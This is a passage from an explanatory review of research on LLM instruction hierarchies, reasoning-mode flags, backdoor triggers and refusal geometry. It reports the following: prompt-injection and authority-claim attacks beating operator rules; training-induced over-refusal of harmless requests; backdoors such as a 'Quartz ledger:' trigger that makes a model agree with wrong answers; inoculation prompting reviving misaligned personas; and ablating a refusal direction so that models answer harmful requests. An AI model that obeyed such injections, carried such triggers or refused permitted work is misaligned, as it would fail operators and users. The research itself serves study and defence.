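where A is 0 for system instructions, 1 for user instructions and 2 for everything else, K is the depth of the hierarchy, and M is a large constant. A solver, a program that searches for exact solutions, then picks the compatible set of instructions with the greatest total weight. If M is 10, eleven user instructions can outvote one system instruction that conflicts with them all. If M is larger than the total number of instructions, they never can. A model that adds up influences would need the same property to pass the dominance test. The gap between ranks would have to exceed anything that lower-ranked text could contribute.

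### Position, role and label

A system message usually differs from a tool result in its position, its role tag and the wording that announces its source. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) separates the effects of these three differences with a benchmark called WhoWins. Each of its 1,080 scenarios has up to five conflicting instructions, such as five ways to capitalise the same field names. The instructions come from an operator's policy, a repository's configuration file, the user, a tool result and a saved memory note. The researchers kept the wording of each instruction fixed and changed only how it reached the model.

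They collected 1,887,356 replies from 14 open-weight models with 0.6 to 122 billion parameters, and scored them with code. The Qwen models ran with reasoning on and off, giving 26 setups in total. Most results are percentages of the "decided" replies, meaning those that followed one of the conflicting instructions.

Models followed the first of two conflicting lines 72–95% of the time when both were in the same message, but only 23–63% of the time when each had its own message. The single-message result is the opposite of the tie-break in OpenAI's checking prompt, which favors the later line. Even OpenAI's gpt-oss models followed the first line about three-quarters of the time.

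The model families differed when the conflicting lines were in separate messages. The table's second column covers conflicts between the user's line, the tool result and the memory note. The third covers conflicts between an operator's line that comes first and a later line.

| Family | Later line wins | Operator's line wins | Effect of real system role in tool and file tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 69–89% | 6–17% | −6 to −49 points |
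| Qwen 3.5 | 60–81% | 12–42% | −9 to −30 points |
| gpt-oss | 51–58% | 63–76% | −11 to −14 points |

The Qwen models tend to follow the latest message. Qwen 3 followed the operator's line even less often than other early lines. In gpt-oss, which OpenAI trained on the hierarchy, the operator's line won most decided conflicts, but the models often took no action. If those replies count as losses, the operator's line won 51% of the time in the 120-billion-parameter model and 35% in the smaller one, compared with about 30% in the largest Qwen 3.5. Training probably explains part of the difference between the families, but their chat formats also differ, and there are only two gpt-oss models.

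More surprisingly, the last column shows that when the task was to call a tool or write a file, the operator's policy won less often when it was in the real system message (the developer message for gpt-oss) than when the same labelled text opened the chat as a user message. This happened in all 26 setups.

That doesn't prove the system role weakens an instruction. The chat templates also put the tool definitions in the system or developer message, so moving the policy changes its position relative to them. In formatting tasks, which offer no task tools, none of the setups showed the drop, and the real role helped gpt-oss by 11–14 points.

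For gpt-oss, the developer role also helped when the policy came last. The policy then won 88% of conflicts as a developer message and 54–63% as labelled user text, a difference of about 1.4 to 1.8 in log-odds. However, the role helps in some tasks and hurts in others, so it can't be adding a fixed amount everywhere.

Claims of authority in a message's text can matter more than its role. Laddha and colleagues report that the earlier benchmark *Control Illusion* found that phrases such as "CEO requires" in a user message influenced models more than the system role did. This fits the evidence from role probes that style usually outweighs tags.

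Stating the ranks explicitly helps, but it doesn't make models reliable. In another WhoWins test, each line had a priority number and the prompt explained that the lower number wins. The largest Qwen 3.5 model followed this rule in 95% of decided replies with reasoning on, up from 76% with reasoning off. But no setup reached 95% of usable replies, which also include those that followed neither line, even with only two priority levels. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 followed the rule in 98.5% of decided replies but only 87% of usable ones, because in most of its failures it followed neither line.

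Users would rarely learn that the model had dropped an instruction. When two lines conflicted, at most 2.9% of decided replies mentioned the conflict or hedged.

These are mostly one-line instructions in English, written by a language model. When the researchers placed 50 of the scenarios in realistic text, gpt-oss followed the operator's line 15–30 points less often, while Qwen followed it more often in some cases and less often in others.

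### Training on conflicts

IH-Challenge is a set of training tasks that OpenAI made to teach models the instruction hierarchy. Guo and colleagues designed it to address three problems. A model may break a rule because the task is hard rather than because it ranks the instructions wrongly. If another language model judges the replies, the model in training may learn to fool the judge. The model may also learn a shortcut, such as refusing whenever the word "password" appears.

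The training, which they applied to GPT-5-Mini, works as follows:

1. A language model writes a task with a simple higher-ranked instruction (such as "include the word kiwi"), a gap for a lower-ranked message, and a short Python program that grades replies. The researchers test each program on replies that should pass and replies that should fail, then review the tasks by hand.
2. An attacker model with no safety guardrails fills the gap. It proposes a message, sees whether the current version of GPT-5-Mini breaks the rule, and revises the message until it stops or runs out of attempts.
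3. GPT-5-Mini replies several times to the finished prompt, and the program grades each reply.
4. Reinforcement learning makes replies that pass more probable and replies that fail less probable.

The attacker's weights never change, but its attacks get harder because it tests them on a model that keeps improving. The researchers also mix in ordinary tasks, such as writing and tool use, to preserve the model's other abilities.

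Some tasks penalise models for refusing too often. In one, the higher-ranked message gives a password and says it isn't confidential. The attacker then rewrites a harmless request to make it look forbidden, and the model fails if it refuses.

When the researchers left these tasks out, the average robustness score rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%. But the score on harmless requests fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and helpfulness on a separate set of safety tests fell from 77.3% to 61.3%. A model can thus raise its robustness score by refusing more often, so that score means little without the score on harmless requests. Wang and colleagues found that their training taught a model different shortcuts, which relied on position and the type of task.

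### Gains and gaps

Across 16 benchmarks, the full training raised average robustness from 84.1% to 94.1%, a gain of about 1.1 in log-odds if we treat the averages as single probabilities. Some benchmarks used tasks and attacks unlike those in training.

Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to attack the models and refine their attempts. The model resisted every attack on 63.8% of tasks before training and 88.2% after, although the testers made more attempts per task against the trained version (52 instead of 33). The success rate per attempt fell from 1.5% to 0.4%. When the trained model also checked its own replies for violations, the testers succeeded on 7.1% of tasks.

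The drop in general performance was fairly small. Scores on science and maths tests hardly changed. In ordinary chats, the model's replies beat those of OpenAI's older o1 66% of the time, down from 71%, and a score for user preferences fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

The gains also depended on which roles were in conflict. The robustness score rose from 0.84 to 0.95 when user instructions conflicted with the system message, and from 0.83 to 0.95 when they conflicted with the developer message. It stayed at 0.86 when the developer message conflicted with the system message. If the model had learned that a higher rank always wins, we would expect that score to rise as well. Training may have taught it something narrower, such as to give user instructions less weight. Conflicts between system and developer messages might also be subtler or harder to grade reliably, which could explain why the score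 didn't change.

Yang and colleagues' training also had uneven results. They used their solver to label 43,380 examples, then trained small models to prefer replies that followed the solver's decisions. They describe this as compiling discrete decisions into continuous parameters, which is close to what developers want from any discrete control.

With the most consistent version of the training, Qwen3-4B's score for identifying a text's language when instructions conflicted rose from 4.5 to 70.7 out of 100. Its accuracy at following system rules in a single exchange rose only from 33.5% to 47.6%, and its resistance to requests for the system prompt fell from 25.6% to 20.3%. In Llama-3.1-8B, the language score rose from 0.6 to 15.2 when instructions conflicted but fell from 95.4 to 47.9 when they agreed.

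Using the solver directly, without this training, also helped on some tasks but not others. The solver chose which instructions to keep before Qwen3-4B replied. Accuracy under conflict rose from 1% to 77% on a task that used the messaging service Slack, but the language identification score barely moved, from 4.5 to 4.6. Although the solver's decisions are exact, it depends on other software to split the text into instructions and spot the conflicts.

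### OpenAI's newer models

WhoWins covers no closed models, and GPT-5-Mini is no longer current. OpenAI's more recent tests separate direct attacks, in which a user tries to override a higher-ranked message, from indirect attacks, in which a prompt injection reaches the model through outside content. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the figures for Astra, its most capable model when it came out in September 2026. The other figures come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* and Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026).

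| Model | Direct attacks resisted | Indirect attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.95% | 96.23% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 99.99% | 97.13% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.99% | 99.79% |

Indirect attacks are probably harder to resist because the model can't ignore every request in outside text. Sometimes, as with the inbox, the user has asked it to act on those requests.

The attacks in these tests come from GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI built to find such weaknesses and also uses in training. The scores may therefore overstate how well the models resist unfamiliar attackers. In a separate test, the security company Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks from its own competitions. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed at least once 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol.

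If Astra's failure rate on OpenAI's indirect attacks applied independently to each of 15 attempts, at least one attempt would succeed about 3% of the time. The two tests use different attacks, so both figures could be right, and the gap between them shows how much a measured failure rate depends on the attacker.

### More ranks than roles

Role tags provide only a few ranks, but a coding agent may read instructions from a dozen sources. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) labeled each instruction in the prompt with a priority number and told the model which numbers take precedence. They tested up to 12 levels on 853 coding and instruction-following tasks. The instructions conflicted openly, and the tests included no disguised attacks.

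The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7% of the tasks. GPT-5.4 passed 39.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 33.2%. These figures understate the models' ability because one mistake fails the whole task. In the instruction-following half, a reply had to satisfy almost 13 requirements on average. A model with a 95% chance of satisfying each one independently would pass only about half of those tasks. Flaws in the benchmark might also limit even a perfect model to around 80%.

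A more controlled comparison suggests that the conflicts themselves reduce accuracy. Zhang and colleagues increased the number of priority levels from six with no conflicts to 12 with up to 11 conflicts, while keeping the number of instructions a reply had to satisfy constant. Accuracy fell by 7 to 24 points, depending on the model, although the longer list of instructions may also have contributed.

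Reasoning raised GPT-5.4's pass rate on the coding tasks from 15.5% with reasoning off to 60.9% at high effort. A model that writes out which instruction takes priority has more chances to apply the rule, but it replies more slowly.

### Where reasoning models fail

A wrong reply doesn't show whether the model failed to apply the hierarchy or never noticed the conflict. Kariyappa and Suh divide the process into three stages: finding the relevant instructions, deciding which ones prevail, and writing a reply that obeys them. For each failure, another model read the written reasoning and identified the first stage that went wrong.

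One experiment placed zero, four or eight harmless exchanges between a system instruction and a user request that conflicted with it. On rules about format and wording, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B mostly chose the wrong instruction when no exchanges separated the two. With more exchanges between them, its reasoning increasingly left out or misstated the system instruction. Gemma-4-31B-IT shifted in the same direction but failed less often.

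In most of Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures on the safety tests, by contrast, the model reached the right decision in its reasoning but broke the rule in its reply. In one of the researchers' examples, a system message forbade revealing an access code, and the user asked for the system's instructions as pseudocode. The model noted in its reasoning that the access code must not appear in the reply, then included it in the pseudocode.

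Written reasoning is an incomplete record of a model's internal process, so some of these diagnoses may be wrong. But the stage at which a model fails helps show whether it has learned the hierarchy. A model that misses an instruction may still have a sound rule for ranking the ones it finds. If it finds both instructions and picks the wrong one, the rule is unreliable. If it picks the right one and then doesn't follow it, the rule guides its reasoning without controlling its output.

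Adaptive attacks gave more evidence that recognising a conflict isn't enough. Kariyappa and Suh's input check warns the model about a conflict before it replies, but almost all of the attacks that succeeded did so even though the check had flagged them.

### A learned rule or a higher probability?

Even a score of 99.99%, or log-odds of about 9.2, could come from a large but limited preference for higher-ranked text rather than a reliable rule. To tell the two apart, researchers have to change the input in ways that should affect only one of them.

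Under an exact rule, irrelevant details wouldn't affect the outcome. Zhang and colleagues changed their priority numbers by up to 3 in either direction but kept their order the same, so the same instructions should have won. In five of six models, 8–17% of tasks switched between passing and failing. Some of those switches may be ordinary variation between runs, so the test needs a control that reruns the original prompts. The effects of position in WhoWins are much larger and harder to attribute to noise. They are strong evidence against an exact rule in the Qwen models and weaker evidence against one in gpt-oss.

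Tests with reminders are less informative. When Guo and colleagues repeated the higher-ranked instruction after the lower-ranked one, the original GPT-5-Mini became more robust. Basic safeguards of this kind did little for the trained version, and some made it worse. Reminders would help less if the trained model already followed the rule, but simple addition also predicts a smaller benefit. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a score of 84.1% by about 9 points and a score of 94.1% by less than 4.

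As with a role tag, a better test is whether training shifts the curve of behaviour against pressure or flattens it. Suppose that the log-odds of obeying a system rule are 3 − 0.5n when the user repeats a conflicting request n times. On a benchmark with two requests, the model obeys 88% of the time. Training could raise this to 95% in either of two ways:

- It could add 0.9 to the log-odds, which gives 3.9 − 0.5n. The user then wins more often than not after eight requests.
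- It could make each request count for a tenth as much, which gives 3 − 0.05n. The user then needs more than 60 requests.

The benchmark would give both models the same score, though only the second has moved toward dominance.

Guo and colleagues came close to such a test when they trained an attacker against a fixed copy of their improved model. The attacker rarely succeeded at first, but its success rate climbed as it trained, which suggests that the model's resistance has limits. The attacker may have found messages that the model mistook for higher-ranked ones, so the result doesn't show that lower-ranked text outweighed the rule.

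To rule that out, researchers would have to look inside the model. They could edit the activations that represent who wrote a message without changing its words, much as Shih and colleagues edited the stored state of a puzzle. If the model uses a rule about rank, changing a message's apparent author from user to system should change which instruction wins, whatever the instructions ask for and wherever they appear. If the edit only gives that message somewhat more influence, the hierarchy is a graded preference.

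## Do mode flags put a model into a separate mode?

A mode flag should be easier to learn than a ranking of instructions, because the model only has to choose between two ways of working that it practised in training, rather than compare messages. The most common flag turns reasoning on or off. It nearly always determines whether the model writes a separate reasoning block, but when the block is off, some of the reasoning appears in the answer instead. Rare strings planted in training can switch behaviour far more completely, so this leakage probably comes from what the two modes share and how developers train them.

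### One model, two modes

Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 models are a well-documented example. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the developers first trained the largest models to reason at length, using worked solutions and then reinforcement learning. They then fine-tuned these models on a mixture of "on" and "off" examples, in a stage called thinking mode fusion. The "on" examples contain reasoning the model itself had written, and the "off" examples are direct answers about coding, maths, translation and other subjects. A final round of reinforcement learning covered more than 20 kinds of task, including responding correctly to the flag.

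The flag is ordinary text, either "/think" or "/no_think", in the system message or the user's message. In the "/no_think" examples, the assistant's turn also begins with an empty reasoning block. If a conversation contains several flags, the model should follow the last one.

A developer can also turn reasoning off without the written flag, by having the harness fill in an empty reasoning block in advance. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) describes the template setting that does this in Qwen3. Users can't easily override the setting, because the block comes after everything they write. But they can override a written flag in the system message by typing the opposite one, because the model follows the last flag it receives.

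In ordinary use, written flags may still be more reliable than template cues. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes early experiments in which written flags switched modes more reliably, and its models don't use the empty block.

Qwen's developers tested switching between thinking and non-thinking modes with long conversations that contained randomly placed mode flags. Qwen3-32B scored 88.7 after the thinking mode fusion stage of training and 98.9 after the final stage. If we read these scores as percentages, the log-odds of a correct switch rose from 2.1 to 4.5. Smaller models such as Qwen3-8B learned both modes by imitating larger ones.

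Qwen3 can also work between the two modes. The harness can cut off the reasoning after any number of tokens and insert a sentence saying that time is short, and the model then answers from its reasoning so far. The developers never trained this ability. Accuracy rose smoothly as they allowed more reasoning, so the amount of reasoning provides gradual control even though the flag has only two values.

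Newer models still have such switches. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) lists the settings for Qwen3.8 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Of the 21 open multimodal models in *S1Arena-MM* (2026), 13 have an official thinking mode.

### Reasoning with the switch off

In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured how much reasoning the flag removes. They ran Qwen3-8B in both modes on AIME24 (a maths competition), MATH500 (easier maths problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). They measured accuracy and length, and counted reflection words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively" across all answers.

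| Benchmark | Reasoning | Accuracy | Average tokens | Reflection words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | On | 63% | 11,395 | 12,184 |
| AIME24 | Off | 24% | 4,062 | 184 |
| MATH500 | On | 93% | 4,384 | 83,703 |
| MATH500 | Off | 83% | 958 | 646 |
| GPQA | On | 59% | 7,451 | 66,152 |
| GPQA | Off | 48% | 1,365 | 616 |

The flag shortened the output by 64–82% and removed more than 98% of the reflection words, but 4,062 tokens is long for a direct answer. In one example from AIME24, the model left its reasoning block empty, then worked through the problem in the answer and stopped partway to say that something was wrong.

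Wang and colleagues also had another model, GPT-OSS-20B, judge the answers of three Qwen3 models. It found reasoning in 92–100% of the "off" answers. This figure overstates the leakage, because the judge counted any chain of reasoning in the visible answer, and a normal worked solution to a maths problem contains one. The prompt in the AIME24 example also asks the model to reason step by step. The reflection words, such as "wait", are better evidence of leakage because they serve little purpose in a direct answer.

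Prompts like that one also test dominance. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) compares six settings, from reasoning on to the strongest suppression. In one, the template turns reasoning off but the user adds "Think step by step", and the model reasons in its ordinary answer instead. The flag therefore controls the reasoning block much more reliably than it controls whether the model reasons. In the strongest suppression setting, the harness writes the opening of the final answer, up to the point where the result belongs, which leaves no room for reasoning before the result.

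To tell whether training a model on one mode changes the other, we need to know how the "off" mode would behave if the model had never been trained on the "on" mode. Wang and colleagues first compared Qwen3-8B with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model without a reasoning mode. On AIME24, the older model averaged 1,729 tokens and used no reflection words. However, Qwen3-8B is also newer, slightly larger and better at maths, and a model may write more simply because it gets further with a hard problem.

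The researchers therefore trained three models from the same starting point, with 80,000 examples each. They trained one only on long reasoning, one only on direct answers, and one on a mixture with slightly more reasoning than direct answers. This comparison is stronger because the models differ only in their training examples.

On MATH500, the direct-answer model averaged 430 tokens, used no reflection words and got 53% right. The mixed model with reasoning off averaged 2,971 tokens, used 64,622 reflection words and got 77% right. Its "off" answers were about two-thirds as long as its "on" answers. With reasoning on, it performed almost exactly like the model trained only on reasoning, so nearly all of the interference was from the reasoning mode into the direct-answer mode.

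The match isn't perfect, because the mixed model was trained on only about 36,000 direct answers, fewer than half as many as the direct-answer model. The size of the effect also varies widely. On AIME24, the same mixed model averaged only 854 tokens with reasoning off and used a single reflection word. In another experiment in the paper, a model trained on an 80,000-example mixture used 5,917 reflection words on MATH500, less than a tenth as many.

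### What training can and can't fix

Wang and colleagues found four ways to shorten the "off" answers, mostly without much effect on accuracy:

- Use more data. With 140,000 examples, "off" answers on MATH500 averaged 776 tokens, compared with 609 for the baseline.
- Use different questions for the two modes. This made "off" answers substantially shorter than pairing both kinds of answer with the same question.
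- Include a larger share of direct answers.
- Teach reasoning first and mix in direct answers later. With 20,000 examples, this cut "off" answers from 2,214 tokens to 870 on MATH500 and from 5,654 to 1,847 on AIME24.

The researchers suggest that long reasoning examples dominate the weight updates when training mixes both kinds of examples from the start, though they haven't tested this directly.

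The final recipe uses 140,000 examples and trains in two phases. It keeps the paired questions because using each question only once would have left less data. Compared with mixed training on 80,000 examples, the recipe cut MATH500 answers with the flag set to "off" from 1,085 tokens to 585, and the reflection words in them from 5,917 to 522. Accuracy stayed at about 63%.

On MMLU-STEM, a test of science and maths knowledge, the same recipe cut "off" answers from 2,014 tokens to 957, but accuracy fell from 81% to 61%. The leaked reasoning was probably producing many of the correct answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary model with no reasoning mode, got 66% on this test and 75% on MATH500. The recipe's "off" mode therefore leaks less reasoning than the mixed model's, but is less accurate than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

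### Separate weights for each mode

If the modes interfere because they share weights, giving each mode its own weights should help. *Path-Lock Expert* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a design with two copies of the feedforward part in every layer, one for each mode. Simple code finds the last flag in the input and selects the matching copy in every layer for the whole reply. The modes still share the attention parts, the embeddings and the output stage. Training on an example of one mode never changes the other mode's copies. The design has about 1.67 times as many parameters as the original model but needs no extra computation per token.

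The selection is exact, so any remaining leakage can't come from the model misreading the flag. The table shows results on AIME24 with reasoning off.

| Starting model | Training | Accuracy | Average tokens | Reflection words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Ordinary | 35.3% | 8,665 | 6.01 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Path-Lock Expert | 44.7% | 4,101 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Ordinary | 3.3% | 1,037 | 0.00 |
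| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Path-Lock Expert | 26.0% | 1,329 | 0.02 |

In the Qwen3 model, separate weights removed 94% of the reflection words and improved accuracy, and performance hardly changed when reasoning was on. The Qwen2.5 comparison is less reliable because the two versions may not have been trained on the same data. The paper says they were, but the ordinary version's MATH500 scores are identical to those in the group's earlier paper, which used an easier dataset. Better data may explain much of the gain in accuracy.

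The Qwen3 version still averaged one reflection word in every three answers, and 4,101 tokens is long for a direct answer. The released Qwen3-4B, which has no separate weights, used fewer reflection words with reasoning off (0.17 per answer), though its answers were three times as long. A mode can also drop reflection words and still produce long answers. On GPQA, the Qwen2.5 version used no reflection words but averaged 3,857 tokens, compared with 775 for the model it started from.

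The remaining leakage depends on the starting model. Answers contained an average of 0.02 reflection words with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.39 with the released Qwen3-4B, which had already learned to reason at length. Wang and colleagues suspect that the shared attention parts carry this habit into the "off" mode. The separate weights may carry it too, because both sets start as copies of the original model's weights. Training on harder problems with longer reasoning improved the Qwen3 model's accuracy but also increased leakage.

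### What the flag changes inside

Activations in the two modes are hard to compare once the model has written a reasoning block, because thousands of tokens of reasoning will change the activations by themselves. A fair comparison has to use activations from before the model writes anything.

*S1Arena-MM* comes close to this in one test, which turned thinking on but closed the reasoning block immediately, so the model answered without writing any reasoning. For the Qwen3.5 models, this prompt is identical to the thinking-off prompt. For Qwen3.8-27B and Google's Gemma 4 models, an extra line or flag still marks thinking as on. With the block closed, those models were 2.0 to 6.4 percentage points less accurate on images and video than with thinking off. This marker must therefore change the computation even when the model writes no reasoning, though the contradiction between the marker and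 the closed block may be what hurts accuracy.

Qwen3's modes also differ in which instructions the model follows. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) copied activations from one mode into the other to see which parts of the network are responsible. The cases it examined included 59 planning requirements that the model met only with reasoning on and 156 precision requirements that it met only with reasoning off. Turning reasoning on to get better answers may therefore make the model miss some exact instructions it would otherwise follow.

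These results show that the modes can be separated, but they don't show that the modes are two distinct states. Nobody has mapped the space between the modes as Finlayson and colleagues mapped the space between languages.

### Strings that flip behaviour

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour set off by a particular input, called the trigger. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave normally until a trigger appeared, and found that the hidden behaviour could survive later safety training.

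*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small model trained to answer questions like "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. But some training examples begin with the phrase "Quartz ledger:", and in those the target response agrees with the user. After training, the model accepts nearly every wrong suggestion that follows the phrase. Without the phrase, it still answers about 88% of questions correctly, as it did before the backdoor was added.

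Some trigger phrases are less reliable than others. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) trained separate copies of Qwen3-8B with nine different triggers for a hidden behaviour, calling an "oracle". Models trained on phrases that look like part of a formatted prompt, such as "Answer Choices: (A)", made the call 94–95% of the time when the phrase was present and 0–18% of the time when it was absent. Models trained on medical phrases such as "mmHg, pulse" made the call in 28–29% of cases without the trigger, nearly as often as a model trained to make the call with no trigger at all (32%). The prompt-like phrases rarely occur in natural text and appear in predictable places, so the model is less likely to confuse them with other text.

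A high success rate also doesn't show that the model needs the exact trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that replacing the original triggers with other words could also produce harmful responses. Moving the trigger within the prompt made little difference. In those models, the trigger seems to be a broad category of input rather than one string.

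A trigger can also depend on meaning and still be narrow. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that activates only when the user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter. An ordinary question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire* doesn't activate it.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters in which a fixed trigger string makes an English text continue in French or German. It used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many directions, only a few of which are active at once. Some directions identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the output language. Removing other directions from the residual stream suppressed the language switch, and adding certain ones produced French or German without the trigger.

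That last result is closer to a separate mode than anything in the work on reasoning flags. The model detects the string, passes a signal along the residual stream and keeps track of the new language later on. Since an artificial version of the signal can replace the string, the switch depends on an internal state. But as with Finlayson and colleagues' language basins, words in the new language also help maintain that state.

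### When related prompts work too

Developers sometimes try to contain bad behaviour by tying it to an instruction, which in effect becomes a mode flag for that behaviour. Fine-tuning on a narrow kind of harmful example, such as insecure code, can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions, a problem researchers call emergent misalignment. Inoculation prompting tries to prevent this by adding an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every harmful training example, then leaving it out when people use the model.

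A behavior trained with one instruction as its flag can also appear under other instructions. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer personal questions as Hitler would when given the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". With that instruction, the model gave its name as Hitler nearly 100% of the time. Without an instruction, it almost never did so in most of the training runs. But the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also triggered the persona at substantial rates. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", the rate ranged from 0% to 90% across training runs that differed only in their random seed.

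With a second inoculation prompt, however, about giving answers that a well-known 20th-century person might have given, only prompts very close to the original revived the persona. The same method can therefore produce a fairly exact trigger or a very loose one, and a developer can't tell which by testing the model without the trigger.

Conditional behaviour can also form by accident. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful chats. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. But when a system message asked for answers formatted as a Python string, 25% were misaligned. The model had learned to behave badly in contexts that looked like coding, although nobody had defined a trigger.

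A new special token might avoid these problems, since it has no meaning for other words to share. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried this with a 120-billion-parameter model in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*. They added a "quarantine" token to the vocabulary and trained the model on documents explaining that AI systems may behave badly only in a context marked by the token. Then they fine-tuned the model to give dangerous advice, with the token in every system message.

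With the plain system message "You are an AI assistant", the model gave dangerous advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a similar model without the explanatory documents. But adding the words "in quarantine mode", without the token, raised the rate from 21% to 51%. "Simulation mode" raised it to 43% and "sandbox mode" to 38%. Before the harmful fine-tuning, none of these prompts had produced dangerous advice.

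The token was new, but in training it appeared in familiar phrases about modes and environments, so those words could become part of the trigger. O'Brien and colleagues didn't test an unrelated phrase such as "in French mode", which would show whether the sentence pattern or the meaning of "quarantine" matters more.

Similarity between activations may explain which prompts work. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, trained two Qwen2.5 models with inoculation prompts and then tried many other system prompts. For each prompt t, they recorded the activation h(q, t) at the last token before the reply, for a range of questions q, and computed

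similarity(t) = average over q of cos(h(q, t), μ),

where μ is the average activation over the training examples and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. They compared this with how often the prompt brought the bad behaviour back on a separate set of questions.

The rank correlation for activation similarity was 0.89 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.77 in the 14-billion-parameter one. For similarity in wording and meaning, measured by a separate text model, the correlations were only 0.67 and 0.51. In another test, the inoculation prompt told the models to write in capitals. Activation similarity again predicted which prompts revived the habit (0.90 and 0.92), but text similarity did not (−0.24 and −0.19).

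These correlations may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the layer with the strongest correlation. They also don't show that the similarity causes the behaviour. Still, they suggest that the model responds to how close its activation is to the training context, rather than to whether a particular string is present. If so, how much a trigger leaks would depend on how many ordinary prompts come close to that context.

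### Why some switches are cleaner than others

How much the two behaviours overlap probably matters most. A model can't both agree with a wrong answer about Peru and correct it, and it makes that choice once, in a short reply. Reasoning at length and answering directly, however, both aim at the right solution to the same problem and use much of the same knowledge. An answer can also contain any amount of reasoning, so the "on" behaviour can reappear at many points in a reply of several thousand tokens.

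Some of the contrast comes from what researchers measure. They test a trigger by checking whether one thing happened. Qwen3's flag also looks clean by that kind of measure, scoring 98.9 for switching modes. If researchers measured how much a backdoored model's style changed without its trigger, they might find leakage there too.

Training data can also teach the model when a mode should not apply. In the Peru example, similar questions appear with and without "Quartz ledger:", and the phrase is the only reliable sign of which answer is correct. Inoculation prompting, by contrast, puts the instruction in every harmful example, and nothing in the data teaches the model that a similar or opposite instruction should have a different effect.

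But contrasting examples aren't always enough. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes that were poisonous if they contained fish and harmless otherwise. The model then gave misaligned answers to 8.7% of questions about boredom on a fishing trip and none about boredom on a road trip. The boundary it had learned covered the sea as well as fish recipes. Wang and colleagues' result on paired questions also fits this explanation poorly, since direct contrasts between the two modes made the reasoning flag slightly less effective.

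It may help to train on examples close to what the model would write anyway. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on its own wrong answers to trivia questions, prompts similar or opposite to the inoculation prompt no longer produced misaligned answers. The exact inoculation prompt still produced them 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. Qwen3-32B did not show the same benefit.

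Finally, training can reward a model for using one mode's behavior in the other. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) used reinforcement learning on models with both modes, rewarding correct answers with reasoning off. Accuracy rose, but the answers also grew longer and contained more words like "wait", and the activations moved toward those of the "on" mode. By intervening on weights, activations and attention heads, the researchers found that much of the improvement came from reasoning the models had already learned in the "on" mode.

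We would expect this if the reward depends only on the final answer. Reasoning raises accuracy, the flag doesn't prevent it, and rewarding a correct answer makes the reasoning that produced it more likely. Training normally puts no such pressure on a backdoored model, because agreeing with wrong answers when the trigger is absent earns no extra reward. A developer could penalise long or reflective answers in the "off" mode, but this would lower accuracy on problems that need reasoning.

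## Is refusal a switch or a threshold?

No flag in the input marks a request for refusal, so the model has to judge each request by its content. The evidence fits a threshold better than a switch, with the model refusing when some graded internal quantity is high enough. Details unrelated to the request can shift that threshold. Refusal often looks like a switch because most replies clearly help or clearly decline.

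### From one direction to many

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) compared activations on harmful and harmless requests and found one direction that seemed to control refusal. Weakening the signal along this direction made models answer harmful requests that they normally refused, while strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones. Weakening the signal had little effect on the models' other abilities, apart from lowering their scores on a truthfulness test.

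This showed that changing one direction is enough to change refusals, but not that no other direction would do. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for more in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. They set two conditions for a refusal direction. Strengthening it must steadily raise the probability of refusal, and removing its influence must stop refusals of harmful requests without changing replies to harmless ones. Instead of a single line, they found cones of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal. A cone consists of all the sums

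r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N·b_N, with every λ at least 0,

where the b's are directions at right angles to each other. In two dimensions, that is a quarter of a plane. The λ's can't be negative because a negative one could work against refusal. In a five-dimensional cone, an equal mixture of all five b's has a cosine of only 0.45 with each of them, so directions that point quite different ways can all control refusal.

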